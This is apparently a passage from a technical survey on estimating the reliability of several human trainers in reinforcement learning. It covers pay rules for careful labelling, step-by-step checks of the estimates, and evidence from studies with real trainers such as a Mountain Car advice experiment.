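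Under linear pay, the shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of repeated questions, and provably no pay rule shrinks it faster. Under a bonus it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Going from 25 to 100 repeated questions cuts the shortfall to a quarter with linear pay and to about two fifths with a bonus. The bonus does worse because a careful person can miss the threshold by bad luck and lose the whole bonus, so the company has to pay more to make up for that risk.

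With a weak check, pay also has to rise faster with the share of matches. Suppose a person who doesn't mind risk would need 1 dollar to make up for the effort of being careful on one more percent of the questions. With the repeated questions above, that extra care raises the share of matches by 0.49 points, so pay has to rise by about 2 dollars per point to make the effort worthwhile. With the expert comparisons, it has to rise by 8 dollars per point.

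These results come from theory and from calculations on existing datasets, and Liu and colleagues didn't pay anyone under either rule. Payment can also only increase effort, so it can't help a trainer who doesn't understand the task. Paying for consistency also rewards trainers who always choose the longer response.

### Checking the estimates, step by step

The checks below go from cheap to expensive, and the first three need no known answers about the real task.

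*Simulating trainers with known reliabilities tests whether the method can recover them.* The simulation should copy the real schedule, with the same numbers of trainers, questions and shared questions. If the estimates are off, a second run with a hundred times as many questions can help show why. Errors that shrink to about a tenth mean that the method works but the real data are too few. Errors that stay the same point to a bug or to parameters that the schedule can't determine, as with the ring of four trainers.

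Freedman and colleagues simulated two trainers with rationalities of 0.01 and 1 and recovered those values with a mean squared error of 0.061, which they call accurate. The typical error is therefore about 0.25, which is small enough to tell the two trainers apart but too large to measure their rationalities precisely. A second simulation should deliberately break the method's assumptions, for example by including trainers who are lenient or who make the same mistakes, to see how wrong the estimates become.

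One way to test the method is to hide a tenth of the real answers, fit it to the rest, and predict the hidden ones. If the other answers make an action 90% likely to be right, a trainer who is right 80% of the time should approve it with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. Among all predictions near 0.74, about 74% should turn out to be approvals. If they don't, the model of the trainers' errors is wrong. Checking approvals and rejections separately can reveal leniency, and checking pairs of trainers can reveal shared mistakes or shared goals, as in the four-way check. Accurate predictions don't prove that the inferred truths are right, because the reversed solution makes exactly the same predictions.

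*Restarting from different starting values* usually takes little computation, even with twenty random starts and one from the majority vote. If some runs end in the mirror image of the others, the sign is ambiguous and the agent needs test questions or a reliable majority. If the runs end in different places that fit equally well, the data don't determine the answer, as with the three trainers whose preferences formed a cycle. Runs that fit worse than others got stuck, and the best fit is the one to keep. Agreement among the runs is reassuring only if the starts were different, since runs that begin near the majority vote tend to end in the same place.

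*Questions with known answers can show whether the weighted vote beats a plain majority.* For the trainers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the weighted vote is only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the majority, and it takes about 830 random test questions for this gap to reach twice its standard error. But the two votes can be compared using just the 12% of questions on which they differ, so it is enough to have specialists answer about 100 of those. The weighted vote should be right on about 60 of them.

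If the weighted vote doesn't beat the majority vote, the trainers may be about equally good or the estimates too noisy, and the majority is the safer choice. If it loses badly, the estimates may be reversed. Chhan and colleagues also compare their crowd's labels with those of its best member. In this example the weighted vote would fail that comparison because it always follows trainer 1.

Comparing each trainer's early and late test scores can reveal drift. With 50 test questions in each half, a trainer whose accuracy stays at 0.8 will show a difference of about 0.08 by chance, while one who falls from 0.9 to guessing (0.5) will show about 0.4. A fall may mean fatigue. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* discusses studies in which a learning system kept asking people questions, and some of them said they "turn their brain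 off".

A trainer's estimated reliability can also change because the agent's behaviour does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), online workers trained a virtual dog, whose behaviour was scripted, to walk to a goal on a grid. On the first step of the last episode, feedback tended to be positive if the dog had behaved badly before and negative if it had behaved well. These trainers were grading improvement, so a method that treats feedback as a judgement of the action itself would record a change in reliability, although the trainers had kept to their own standard. Asking trainers the same test question after good and after bad behaviour would reveal this.

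### Evidence from real trainers

Most methods for estimating several trainers' reliabilities inside a reinforcement learner have been tested only with simulated people. These include MTIRL, TriTrust-PBRL, Deep Crowd-BT, and the methods of Yamagata and colleagues and of Chhan and colleagues. Erskine and colleagues leave collecting human data to future work. Crowd-BT and the methods for labelling images or text have been tested with real crowds, but without an agent that changes while people judge it.

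Chhan and colleagues cite an earlier study of comparisons in reinforcement learning that found human error rates of 12% to 37%, or reliabilities of 0.63 to 0.88. They gave most of their simulated trainers reliabilities between 0.60 and 0.85. Freedman and colleagues report that in three well-known projects on language models, the people who compared responses disagreed with the researchers 23% to 37% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the others had reliabilities of 0.63 to 0.77. If both groups were equally reliable and made independent errors, the range is 0.75 to 0.87. Some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, so neither range measures reliability alone.

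*Human Engagement* provides the clearest comparison of verdicts and recommendations. Twenty students advised an agent on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The best policy is known, so the researchers could score every piece of advice. Ten students judged the car's last action, and ten recommended the next one. All had heard the solution beforehand, and they had half a second per step to respond unless they changed the speed.

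The recommendations were about twice as accurate as the verdicts. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the verdicts were right at most about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Late key presses probably explain part of this, because a verdict that arrives one step late judges the wrong action, while a recommendation to go left is often still correct a moment later. Ten people per group is a small sample, and the average may combine students who were mostly right with others who were mostly wrong. But an agent that assumed a reliability of 0.8 for these verdicts, as several experiments with simulated trainers do by default, would have given them far too much weight.

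Other studies with people measured something else. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes Advise as validated on human trainers, but the experiment it cites, by Cederborg and colleagues, didn't test any estimate of reliability. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), 24 people without machine-learning expertise each trained two agents, one of them with the method behind Advise, and rated how frustrating and intelligent each seemed. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) combined simulations with user studies on Pac-Man and balancing a pole, and kept Pac-Man to a 5×5 board because a larger one would have taken people too long.

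Researchers could run the missing experiment in a set-up like Mountain Car, where the best policy is known. Several people could judge the same recorded moves, and the agent could estimate each person's reliability without access to that policy. The researchers could then compare each estimate with that person's score against the policy.
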